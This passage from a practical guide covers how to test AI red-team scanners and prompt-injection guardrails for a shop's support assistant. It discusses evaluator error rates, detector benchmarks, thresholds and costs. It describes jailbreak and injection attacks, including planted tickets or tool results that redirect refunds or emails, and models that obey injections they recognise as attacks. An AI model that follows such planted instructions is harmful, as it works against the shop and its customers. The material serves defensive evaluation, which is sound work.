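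Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often can't show which system is safer, because they compare unlike measurements or rely on measurements with low validity. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* says that different definitions of "attempt" and "success", and different prompts, change the rate by 50 percentage points or more. The shop therefore can't compare its rate with the one in a competitor's brochure, but it can compare its own scans before and after a change if it keeps these definitions and the prompts the same.

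### The first evidence of unreliable labels

Brokman and colleagues also checked whether the scanners' evaluators were right, which they say nobody had done before. They used about 5,000 attack prompts on Llama 3 8B, Command-R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand, and compared their labels with the scanners'. All four scanners made notable errors. garak was the worst, with an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT and Giskard, which mostly use language models as evaluators, were the most reliable.

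Some of the errors were crude. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it marked a reply offering to produce unethical content as safe. Another required a name followed by a colon, so it missed a successful jailbreak in which the model left out the colon.

Model judges failed in stranger ways. One identified harmful advice in half of a reply but classified the whole reply as safe because the other half contained a refusal. Giskard marked a plain refusal to help with hacking as a failure because it didn't offer users a way to report problems, a requirement that Giskard itself had generated.

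The 37% figure is for a version of garak that is now two years old. It may well be too low for that version, because Brokman and colleagues labelled only replies with a clear outcome, and a real scan also includes ambiguous ones.

### Twenty-two unstable categories

Erez and colleagues returned to the problem in March 2026 with garak 0.13.2. Both studies come from Fujitsu and share some of their authors, so the second isn't independent confirmation, but its method is different. Instead of starting with human labels, the team gave the same replies to two evaluators and counted how often they disagreed. The disagreement rate is

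*D* = (1/*N*) × Σ [*E*₁(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) ≠ *E*₂(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)]

where the bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The gap between two evaluators' success rates can never exceed *D*, but it can be much smaller. Suppose one evaluator flags replies 1 to 20 out of 100 and another flags replies 11 to 30. Both report a success rate of 20%, yet they disagree on 20 replies. A matching headline rate therefore doesn't show that two evaluators agree about which attacks worked, and a developer needs to know which attacks to fix.

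The team ran 25 attack categories against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per model. They report about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. With the temperature at zero, the three runs should have produced almost the same replies, so the number of distinct tests is closer to a third of that. The first evaluator was garak's default for the category, usually a fixed rule. The second was xAI's Grok-4.1, given a general description of what counts as success.

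In 22 of the 25 categories, the two disagreed on more than 5% of replies, the threshold the team had set. In six categories, they disagreed on more than half of replies. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% for Continuation to 97% for Misleading.

To judge which evaluator was wrong when they disagreed, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label every reply in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the other labels, and treated its labels as the reference. garak's default evaluators matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched it 89% of the time. This difference is the improvement in accuracy that the paper reports, and it comes from replacing garak's evaluators with a model judge. A majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 did no better than Grok-4.1 alone.

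The averages conceal large differences between categories:

| Category | What the attack attempts | garak's default evaluator | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Getting the model to accept a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Getting the model to write malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | Derailing the model with repetition | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| DAN | Jailbreaking with a "do anything now" persona | 65.7% | 92.3% |
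| Latent Injection | Hiding instructions inside a document | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Leak Replay | Drawing memorised text out of the model | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Topic | Drawing the model into controversial subjects | 51.2% | 59.5% |

Three categories, Misleading, MalwareGen and Divergence, account for more than half of the gap between the averages. Without them, garak's evaluators average 81% and Grok-4.1 averages 88%. In four categories, including Leak Replay, garak's evaluator was more accurate than Grok-4.1. In the Topic category, neither did much better than chance, which suggests that the category lacks a clear definition of success.

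Latent Injection is the category most like the shop's planted ticket. Replacing its evaluator raises accuracy by two percentage points but adds nearly half of the text the judge has to read. Replacing every evaluator added $5.25 to a scan that cost between $14 and $15, while replacing only the few that gained most added 15 cents and raised average accuracy to 82%. A shop that scans every week could start by replacing only those few.

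The abstract also says that scores can vary by up to 33 points either way depending on the evaluator. The team calculated this margin as the share of replies on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed. It is a worst case, because the measured rate would shift that far only if every disagreement ran in the same direction. The 33-point figure doesn't quite match the table, where an accuracy of 59.5% on Topic implies a margin of about 40 points each way.

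### Can one model check another?

The study's weak point is that its reference labels come from a language model, GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 tends to make the same mistakes as Grok-4.1, their agreement overstates Grok-4.1's accuracy. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.2 and one of the three targets, though the headline comparison uses a judge from another company.

To test the reference, the paper's first author labelled 200 replies by hand, and GPT-5.2 agreed with him on 93%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85. GPT-5.2 called ten failed attacks successful and missed four successful ones. Most of the false successes involved encoded text or terminal control codes, where the attacked model had done only part of what the attack required.

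A reference that is wrong on 7% of replies can shift each accuracy figure by at most 7 points. In the worst case, garak's evaluators would rise from 72% to 79% and Grok-4.1 would fall from 89% to 82%, so the ranking holds. Without the three extreme categories, the ranking is less secure, because such errors could reverse the remaining gap of about 7 points. The 200 labels are also spread over 25 categories, and about eight labels per category are too few to verify any single row of the table. One person labelled all the replies, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

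The 2% accuracy for Misleading is suspicious, because random guessing would be right about half the time. An evaluator that is almost always wrong must either be detecting the outcome reliably and reporting the opposite, or using a very different definition of success.

The measured success rate in this category depends on how the detector defines success. NVIDIA lists one main detector for the probe and three optional ones. One of the optional ones, garak's contradiction detector, counts an attack as successful whenever the reply fails to contradict the false claim, so a reply that merely hedges would count as a success. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records 150 replies from a Mistral Small model to this probe. The success rate was 18% according to the main detector and 63% according to the contradiction detector, so the two must have disagreed on at least 45% of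 the replies. A similar AVID entry for a Liquid AI model gives rates of 35% and 78%.

A reader who sees only "Misleading: 18%" can't tell that another detector in the same scanner would have given a figure more than three times as high. The assessor should ask what each detector counts as a successful attack and whether the shop would count it too.

### What later versions of garak changed

NVIDIA has changed some of the evaluators since version 0.13.2. According to AppSec Santa's list of updates, version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals and 0.15.0 added a trained refusal detector. *Garak Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates 0.15.0 to May 2026 and 0.17.0, the latest version it lists, to September.

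garak's older refusal detector searches replies for typical refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. According to garak's documentation, the phrases come from ChatGPT conversations that developers used to train Vicuna, an early chat model. A newer model that refuses in different words can therefore look as if it had complied. The new detector addresses this weakness with a classifier trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples. The old detector is still available, so an assessor can't tell from the version number alone which of them produced a result.

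NVIDIA now also publishes test results for many detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that these include precision, recall and F1, a combined score that is high only when both precision and recall are high. People labelled some of the test data and language models labelled the rest, so the question about reference labels applies here too. Some detectors have no scores at all. Because garak has changed, the 72% that Erez and colleagues measured is out of date, but garak's labels still need checking.

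### Correcting the rate for evaluator error

Suppose the shop makes 1,000 attempts to get the assistant to promise something outside the policy, and a text evaluator marks 200 of them as successful, a measured rate of 20%. The shop knows from replies its staff labelled by hand that the evaluator detects 80% of successful attacks (its recall, or sensitivity). It correctly marks 90% of failed attacks as failed (its specificity) and wrongly marks the other 10% as successful (its false positive rate).

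With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and true success rate *b*, the measured rate *m* consists of correct flags and false ones:

*m* = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 14%

About 143 of the 1,000 attacks worked. The evaluator flagged about 114 of them as successful and missed the other 29. It also flagged about 86 attacks that had failed, so about 43% of the successes the scanner listed would be false positives.

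This detector is excellent by garak's published grades, the highest of which starts above an F1 of 0.8. Its F1 would be 0.84 on a test set in which half of the replies are successful attacks, but it drops to 0.67 in the shop's scan, where only 14% of attacks succeed. The shop therefore still needs to make the correction, even when a detector has a good grade on someone else's test data.

The corrected success rate depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. If the actual false positive rate were 5%, the corrected success rate would be 20%, and if it were 15%, the corrected success rate would be about 8%. Staff would have to label about 140 failed attacks to measure a false positive rate of 10% to within five percentage points either way. The error rates must also come from the same kind of attack, because accuracy varied so much between garak's categories. A negative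 corrected rate means that the assumed false positive rate is too high for this scan or that the count is unusually low by chance.

Labeling a sample of the scan itself is often simpler. Staff could randomly pick 100 of the 200 flagged replies and 100 of the 800 unflagged ones, then label them without seeing the evaluator's verdict. If they find 57 real successes in the first group and 4 in the second, the estimate is 57% of 200 plus 4% of 800, or 146 successes, close to the corrected figure.

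Checking only the flagged replies reveals false flags but none of the missed attacks. Most of the uncertainty also comes from the sample of unflagged replies. Four successful attacks in that sample of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 1% to 10%, so the evaluator may have missed fewer than 10 successful attacks or nearly 80. Extra labelling time is therefore often better used on unflagged replies.

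Two people should independently label at least part of the sample. If they disagree about whether a reply counts as a promise, the shop needs to clarify its definition of success before faulting the evaluator. Most of this is unnecessary for refunds themselves, because the payment record shows whether one was issued.

### Reporting what the scan leaves open

Current versions of garak attach a 95% confidence interval to a success rate when there are at least 30 results. They use the bootstrap method, which resamples the results at random many times and measures how much the rate varies. According to garak's *Reporting*, the interval also accounts for detector error if garak has the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and otherwise assumes the detector is perfect. An assessor needs to know which kind of interval is in the report, because an interval that assumes a perfect detector can be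 narrow even when the rate is badly wrong.

garak also grades results relative to a group of recent models. garak's *Calibration* warns that a target can score very well on this scale and still have a poor absolute result, if the other models did badly too. For the support assistant, the comparison is odd in any case, because the group consists of models and the assistant is an application with its own prompts and tools. The shop should report the absolute rate.

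If all 200 attempts in a scan fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the attempts are independent and the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so the shop would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower it to 0.1%. A simple bootstrap can't estimate the limit, because every resample of 200 failures contains only failures. The limit also assumes that the evaluator detects every success. If its recall is 80%, the limit rises to about 1.9%.

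Rates this low still matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A report that gives only the 2% would make the assistant look far safer than it is against somebody with a free evening.

garak now reports a measure for this, hit@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* replies to the same prompt is a success, averaged over the prompts. In its documentation's example, five prompts each get five replies. One reply in five succeeds overall, so hit@1 is 20%, but hit@5 is 100% because each prompt works once. If one prompt had worked all five times and the other four never, hit@1 would still be 20%, and so would hit@5. The first pattern calls for a defence against persistence. In the second, the shop has one particular attack to fix.

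The attempts in the second pattern also aren't independent, which can make the calculations above badly wrong. Suppose the 200 clean attempts were 20 prompts with 10 replies each, at temperature zero. The replies to each prompt would be nearly identical, so the scan would amount to about 20 tests, and the limit on the true rate would be about 14% instead of 1.5%. Paraphrases of one attack cause the same problem, but milder. The report should therefore state the number of different attacks as well as attempts.

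An average success rate of 2% might mean that 2 prompts out of 100 always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picked one prompt at random and repeated it 50 times would then have a 2% chance of success, while one who tried 50 different prompts would have a 75% chance. If each attempt instead had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 64%.

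Real attackers also learn from the replies they get, so their chances rise with each attempt, and a fixed list of attacks can't measure that increase. The application can lower their chances by limiting attempts. If the shop suspended refunds by chat after five rejected requests from one account, an attacker with an independent 2% chance per attempt would succeed on about 10% of accounts and would need a new account for every five further attempts.

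## Testing a guardrail before relying on it

A scan of the whole assistant shows how many attacks still work with a guardrail in place, but it shows little about how the guardrail handles messages from honest customers. The shop therefore needs to test the guardrail on both attacks and harmless messages, and the harmless messages take more work to collect.

### Collecting harmless traffic and new attacks

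The harmless items should come from the shop's own logs, with invented names and addresses in place of the real ones. A random sample represents ordinary traffic. The shop should also add a group of harmless messages that mention attacks or sound like commands, such as a customer pasting in a suspicious email to ask whether the shop sent it, or writing "ignore my last message, the parcel turned up". It should score this group separately, because mixing it into the random sample would make such messages look more common than they are. Logs also contain a few real attacks, so staff should read each flagged item before counting it as a false positive.

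Measuring a low false positive rate takes many harmless messages. If the shop tests 10,000 of them and the guardrail flags 10, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Measuring recall takes fewer test items. With 100 different attacks, the shop can measure a recall of 70% to within about nine percentage points.

A guardrail should be tested on attacks that are new to its maker. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. When the test items came from the same datasets as the training items, one classifier ranked a random attack above a random harmless item 99.6% of the time. The figure fell to 91.2% when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, because the classifiers had partly learned to recognise which dataset an item came from instead of whether it was an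 attack.

The shop can test the guardrail with the refund attacks it wrote for its scanner, as long as nobody has sent them to the guardrail's maker. The shop should keep some back to retest the guardrail after the maker updates it.

### Testing messages, documents and tool results separately

A guardrail for the support assistant may have to check customers' messages, retrieved tickets and the results of order lookups. An average score over all three can hide the fact that the guardrail is useless on one of them.

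*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on tool results from two simulated benchmarks. τ-bench simulates retail and airline customer service, and AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without an attacker or a language model, so every result was harmless. Version 2 of ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the τ-bench results. PIGuard, another free detector, gave a banking tool's message "Password updated" its maximum score of 1.00.

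The shop can use the same method to replay past order lookups in its test copy and count how many the guardrail flags. It can then plant attacks in gift messages and tickets and repeat the lookups. Liu counted a result as injected if it differed from the result of the same call in the clean environment. Searching for the planted text would have missed some cases because AgentDojo changes the line breaks.

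False positives also accumulate over a conversation. ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless results but would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because most tasks need several results and a single flag stops the task. The conversation about the cracked kettle might pass through five checks. If each check has a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, about 5% of such conversations will be wrongly flagged at least once.

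The test should give the guardrail text exactly as the live application will. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injection detection on web pages, reports that recall was 14 to 16 points lower on Markdown versions of the pages, even though these versions contained the whole injection. Sheltron, one of Liu's detectors, accepts a label for the source of the text. Labelling the τ-bench results "tool result" instead of "other" cut its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

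### Independent comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in guardrails of three unnamed cloud platforms, as they stood before 10 March 2025, with every filter at its strictest setting. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing products. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, compared 33 systems in *BELLS-O*. *Safety-Flag* (2026) covers content guards, which look for harmful material such as abuse rather than for injections.

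| Test | Guardrail | Attacks or harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42: 123 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts, input filters only | Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| | Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| | Platform 3 | 92% | 13.1% |
| Waibl and colleagues: jailbreaks from four datasets | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Waibl and colleagues: prompt injections from two datasets | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
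| | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Liu: injections in τ-bench tool results | Horizon-Labs | 100.0% | 1% (fixed) |
| | PromptGuard 2, larger model | 57.9% | 1% (fixed) |
| | PIGuard | 52.7% | 1% (fixed) |
| | ProtectAI v2 | 10.1% | 1% (fixed) |
| *Safety-Flag*: harmful content | Llama Guard 3 8B | 65.5% | 4.8% |
| | WildGuard 7B | 89.1% | 13.1% |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Of Platform 3's 131 false positives, 95 were maths questions, which a kettle shop would rarely receive, so the measured false-positive rate of 13.1% is a poor guide to the rate the shop would see.

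Lakera Guard's 81.9% depends partly on how Waibl and colleagues labelled the prompts. They labelled them by intent, so a harmless question wrapped in a jailbreak counted as harmless. A shop whose customers never write like that might be happy to block such prompts. But honest customers sometimes paste in odd text, and the 14.4% rate on the injection datasets would be a problem for any shop.

In Unit 42's tests, output filters caught at most two harmful replies per platform. The model often refused the request itself, which left nothing for the filter to block. To test an output guardrail, the shop should therefore give it prepared harmful replies rather than wait for the model to write some.

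Dedicated guardrails don't always beat a general model. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) reported that asking a general LLM whether a question was harmful worked much better than the specialised products on the market. A year later, Waibl and colleagues, who continued that project, found that the best systems of both kinds detected harmful content equally well, and that the dedicated ones were about five times faster. General models were still better at detecting jailbreaks. Lakera Guard and PIGuard were best at detecting prompt injection, and no general model caught more than 69.2% of injections, although Waibl and colleagues had asked them to look for harm rather than injection.

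A content guard is also a poor substitute for an injection detector. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 1B on retrieved documents. The model caught 43.7% of the attacks and flagged 45.9% of the harmless documents, which is no better than guessing. The paper promotes a competing detector, but the result is plausible because Meta didn't train Llama Guard to detect injections.

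### One detector with very different scores

PIGuard's results depend heavily on the test. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a November 2025 post on Mozilla.ai's blog, recommends PIGuard for its performance on BIPIA, a public collection of attacks planted in emails and tables. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables, and the post calls it permissive enough to let harmless prompts through.

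The post's own figures suggest otherwise. PIGuard's precision was 79% in the email test, which had 11,250 attacks and 11,248 harmless prompts. It therefore caught about 10,800 attacks and wrongly flagged about 2,870 harmless prompts, roughly a quarter of them. The table test implies the same rate. The harmless prompts also came from a different collection, so the test doesn't show how PIGuard handles an ordinary email.

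Liu then searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the BIPIA attacks but only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo's tool results. None of the BIPIA attacks in Liu's main test appeared word for word in the training data, so PIGuard hadn't simply memorised them, but it had learned from emails and tables built in the same way.

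Having seen an attack's wording in training did not help PIGuard detect it in the τ-bench results. Its training data included, as short prompts, 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in those results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the results containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on text planted in documents and tool results, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the test attacks. A buyer should therefore ask what kind of input a guardrail was trained on, as well as which attacks.

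Liu's paper is a single-author preprint, and an AI assistant wrote the code and ran the experiments under Liu's direction. The scripts are public, so a buyer can rerun them. Both agent benchmarks are simulations, and real tool results are messier.

### Makers' scores beside independent ones

Meta's PromptGuard is one of the few products with comparable scores from both its maker and an outsider. The figures below are recall at a 1% false positive rate. The first column comes from Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, and the other three come from Liu.

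| Model | Meta's private English test | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 21.2% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PromptGuard 2, smaller | 88.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger | 97.5% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |

Meta's private test measures how well PromptGuard 2 detects explicit jailbreak techniques, which is all the model is meant to do, so the lower scores don't show that Meta exaggerated. In Meta's AgentDojo experiment, PromptGuard 2 cut the attack success rate by 57%, which is in line with Liu's experiment. But a shop that expected 97.5% recall on planted tickets would get far less. On BIPIA, the older PromptGuard beats both newer models.

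Most products have fewer published results to compare. Help Net Security's *Arcjet enables inline defense against prompt injection in production AI systems*, a product announcement, gives neither recall nor a false positive rate. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory of 17 products, lists every product's laboratory test as pending. Some comparisons come from competitors. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested products from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and others alongside their own company's. Their conclusion that stricter filtering often makes an application less usable fits the independent results, but a buyer shouldn't rely on their ranking.

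### Over-blocking since NotInject

In 2024, researchers began to measure over-blocking, which they call over-defence. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore". None of the four open-source detectors tested classified more than 60% of these prompts correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper also presented its own detector, InjecGuard, and reported far better results for it.

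InjecGuard appears to be the same model as PIGuard, since Liu got identical scores from the two on every input. The model was meant to reduce over-blocking, but it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. These false positives seem to come from formatting rather than trigger words. The password confirmation it flagged contains no trigger word, and when Liu stripped the markup from the description pages of software projects, PIGuard's false positive rate on them fell from 24.6% to 5.6%.

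Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar limit in the usual remedy for false positives, which is to train a detector on extra harmless examples that look like attacks. The training nearly eliminated false positives on test prompts written in the same style as the examples, but many remained on security-related prompts from public collections. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 and still flagged about a third of those public prompts.

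Shire and Kim found no threshold that gave any of the three detectors they trained an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. The lowest average false positive rate among the three was 22.6%. The prompts are a deliberate stress test, so a shop would see far fewer false positives in ordinary traffic. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports a worse result for the open-source toolkit LLM Guard, which caught no attacks when its false positive rate on harmless prompts with attack-like language was held to 1%. According to Agent Security Index, LLM Guard's developers stopped maintaining it in July 2026.

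Some guardrails avoid over-blocking, however. On both of Liu's agent benchmarks, PromptGuard 2 and Horizon-Labs flagged less than 1% of the harmless tool results at their default thresholds.

### Choosing a threshold

A detector's default threshold is often 0.5, which may not suit a given application's traffic. *PromptShield* (2025) tested Meta's first PromptGuard at several thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99988 reduced the share of harmless items flagged from 2.9% to 1.0%, but also reduced the share of attacks caught from 22.8% to 12.8%.

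The shop should choose the threshold on one half of its test items and measure the result on the other half. Using the same items for both would make the guardrail look better than it is. The shop also has to choose the threshold again after each update. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times on the same data with different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

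Suppose again that 100 of the shop's 100,000 messages are attacks, and that the shop can choose between two thresholds. The low threshold gives 90% recall with a 1% false positive rate, and the high one gives 70% recall with a 0.1% false positive rate. One missed attack in ten leads to a wrong refund, which costs $80 on average, so the average missed attack costs $8. Each wrongly blocked customer costs $4 in staff time.

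| | Low threshold | High threshold | No guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 999 | about 100 | 0 |
| Cost of missed attacks | $80 | $240 | $800 |
| Cost of blocked customers | $3,996 | $400 | $0 |
| Total | $4,076 | $640 | $800 |

The high threshold is the cheapest choice. The low threshold catches the most attacks but costs the shop five times as much as having no guardrail.

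The better threshold depends on the size of the refund. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 20 more attacks but blocks 899 more customers, or about 45 customers for each extra attack caught. The low threshold is therefore cheaper only if a missed attack costs more than about $180, which is 45 times the cost of a blocked customer. In a shop that sells $2,000 laptops, where one missed attack in ten still succeeds, a missed attack costs $200 on average. The low threshold then costs $5,996 in total and the high one $6,400.

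The shop can also reduce the cost of a false positive. If a flag only held the refund for a quick $1 staff check, the break-even point would fall from $180 to $45. These figures leave out customers who give up and never come back, and losing them could easily cost more than the staff time.

### Delay, running costs and outages

Waibl and colleagues found that PIGuard, a small detector, costs about $1.90 per 100,000 prompts, while GPT-5.2, a general model, costs $95 to check the same number of replies. Even $95 is less than the cost of the false positives at either threshold. The difference in delay usually matters more. PIGuard took 0.21 seconds per prompt and GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds, so five GPT-5.2 checks in a row would add more than five seconds to a conversation.

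The shop should measure how long the guardrail's checks take in slow cases as well as typical ones, with as many simultaneous customers as it expects on a busy day. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system in live use whose designers wanted 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. At up to 50 requests a second, half of the checks finished within about 25 milliseconds and 90% within about 61.

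That system meets its target partly by rejecting any prompt above a length limit, which affects 2.1% of its traffic. In a support chat, the rejected messages could well be the longest and most careful complaints. Other detectors ignore any text past their limit. The shop should find out which of these its guardrail does, count harmless messages rejected for length as false positives, and check that the guardrail reads long tickets in full.

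The shop also has to decide what the application does when the guardrail crashes or takes too long. It can let traffic through unchecked (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). The support assistant could do both, answering questions from the help pages as usual but passing every refund request to staff until the guardrail works again. The shop should switch off the guardrail in its test copy to confirm that this happens, and check that the log shows which messages went unchecked.

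### Why a fixed test overstates protection

Like a scan with a fixed list of attacks, a fixed test of a guardrail doesn't account for real attackers' ability to retry and adapt to the replies they get. Even without adapting, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts against a guardrail with 90% recall has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it.

Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Liu therefore treats the detection rates in the paper as upper limits. The false positive rates don't have this weakness, because honest customers aren't trying to beat the filter, so a shop can rely more on its measured false positive rate than on its measured recall.

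### Is a beatable filter worth having?

Some security specialists think a filter that attackers can beat is a weak basis for security. In *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, Help Net Security interviews Peter Garraghan, chief executive of the security company Mindgard. Mindgard's research found that guardrails, which are often AI classifiers themselves, share some weaknesses with the models they protect. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that model-based guardrails make unwanted actions less likely but can't guarantee that an agent will never take one. It recommends symbolic guardrails, which enforce fixed rules in code.

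Filters are useful because they make attacks take more work and leave a record. An attacker needs ten attempts on average to get one past a filter with 90% recall, and about three if recall is 70%. But the attacker may have to do that work only once, because a message that gets through may work again from another account, and its author can share it.

A guardrail's record of flagged messages may be worth more than its ability to block them. Netskope's *Why Native AI Guardrails Fail SecOps* points out that a company's own guardrail can show whether a blocked user gave up or kept trying. Netskope has products to sell, but the arithmetic supports its point. Suppose the shop alerts its staff when the guardrail flags three out of five messages from one account. With 90% recall, someone who sends five attacks sets off the alert 99% of the time. With a 1% false positive rate, five harmless messages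 set it off about once in 100,000 times if the errors are independent. They won't be entirely independent, because a customer who keeps pasting in the same suspicious email may get a flag every time. Even so, such alerts would be far more reliable than single flags.

A separate filter can also catch attacks that the main model falls for, even if the filter is no more capable than that model. *BrowseSafe++* tested fifteen models on carrying out tasks on web pages and, separately, on detecting injections in them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model recognised it as an attack when asked to look for one. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* similarly describes models that answered questions they had correctly identified as harmful.

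The critics are right about refunds, because a delivery-date check in the refund tool works regardless of what a customer writes in a ticket. The case for filters is stronger where nobody can write such a rule, for example to catch a reply that promises something the shop never offered.

If the refund tool checks whether a customer is entitled to a refund, a missed attack may well cost the shop less than about $5.70. Below that amount, with the costs above, even the high threshold loses money, because it blocks about 100 customers to catch 70 attacks. In that case, the shop would do better to have the guardrail log suspicious refund requests and alert staff to repeated ones, without blocking anybody.

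## Turning attack results into defences

Once the shop has confirmed that an attack works, it has to decide where to block similar attacks. The best repair for a wrongful refund is usually a check in the refund tool. But a check in a tool cannot stop the assistant from promising a free kettle in its reply or repeating a false claim from an old ticket. For these failures, the shop can write a new blocking rule or add the attack to a guardrail's training data. The model's maker can also train the model itself to resist the attack.

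### Writing a blocking rule

Suppose a scan shows that the assistant promises free replacements to customers who claim that a manager has already approved one. Staff should first rerun the attack and read the replies, in case the evaluator was wrong. They then work out what the successful versions have in common and turn it into a rule, such as "flag any message that claims prior approval by staff". Before releasing the rule, they test it on new versions of the attack and on harmless messages from the logs. This rule could easily flag harmless messages, because honest customers also write that someone on the phone promised them a replacement.

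In the earlier cost example, a missed attack cost the shop $8 on average and a wrongly blocked customer cost $4, so a new rule pays for itself only if it blocks fewer than two extra customers for each extra attack it catches. If the rule newly flags 3 of 10,000 harmless messages, it would block about 30 customers per 100,000 messages and would have to catch more than 15 attacks that the guardrail now misses. Because three flags is a small count, the true number of blocked customers could be anywhere from about 6 to 88. The shop can narrow that range by running the rule on live traffic for a few weeks with blocking turned off and reading the messages it flags.

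Promptfoo, the scanner maker, sells a product that automates much of this work. The customer scans an application, and the product turns the successful attacks into written policies, according to Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails*. The guardrail first checks each live message against fixed patterns. If none matches, a language model compares the message with the policies and gives it a severity between 0 and 1. The customer sets the severities at which the guardrail warns about a message or blocks it.

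The policies stay the same until the customer regenerates them after a new scan. Regenerating them replaces the automatic policies but keeps any the customer wrote by hand. The scans don't produce policies for tool calls, so the shop would have to write its own policy for refund requests. Promptfoo acknowledges that the guardrail blocks only patterns similar to vulnerabilities already found, and that an entirely new type of attack requires another scan.

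The product also merges overlapping policies. In an example from an older version of the Promptfoo page, three policies against particular kinds of role-play jailbreak become a single policy against adopting another persona to get around safety rules. The broader policy is more likely to catch new variations, but also more likely to block harmless requests, such as a customer asking the assistant to answer like a pirate to amuse her son. The older page calls the false positive rate "minimal" without giving a number. The current page advises customers with too many false positives to look for overly broad policies, so the shop should repeat its test on harmless messages every time it regenerates the policies.

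### Adding attacks to a guardrail's training data

Someone has to describe an attack to write a rule for it, while a classifier can learn from examples, though the examples need more preparation. The developer collects successful attacks, labels the exact text that carried each one, and adds harmless text of the same kind. Before training, the developer sets aside some of both as a test set. After training, the developer chooses a threshold on another small set and checks the result on the test set.

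*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) applies this method to assistants that read business tools, or "integrations", such as Gmail, Jira and Salesforce. The benchmark has 215 scenarios across 24 integrations. In each run, an attacking model writes new text, which the benchmark plants in a tool result. The attacks exploit gaps in the user's request. In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to email a summary to an account's owner, and a planted note supplies a different address. The equivalent at the shop would be a delivery note saying that this customer's refunds now go to another card.

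Without a guardrail, the success rate of these attacks ranged from 32% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. The rates would be lower on a random set of scenarios, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios where an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5.

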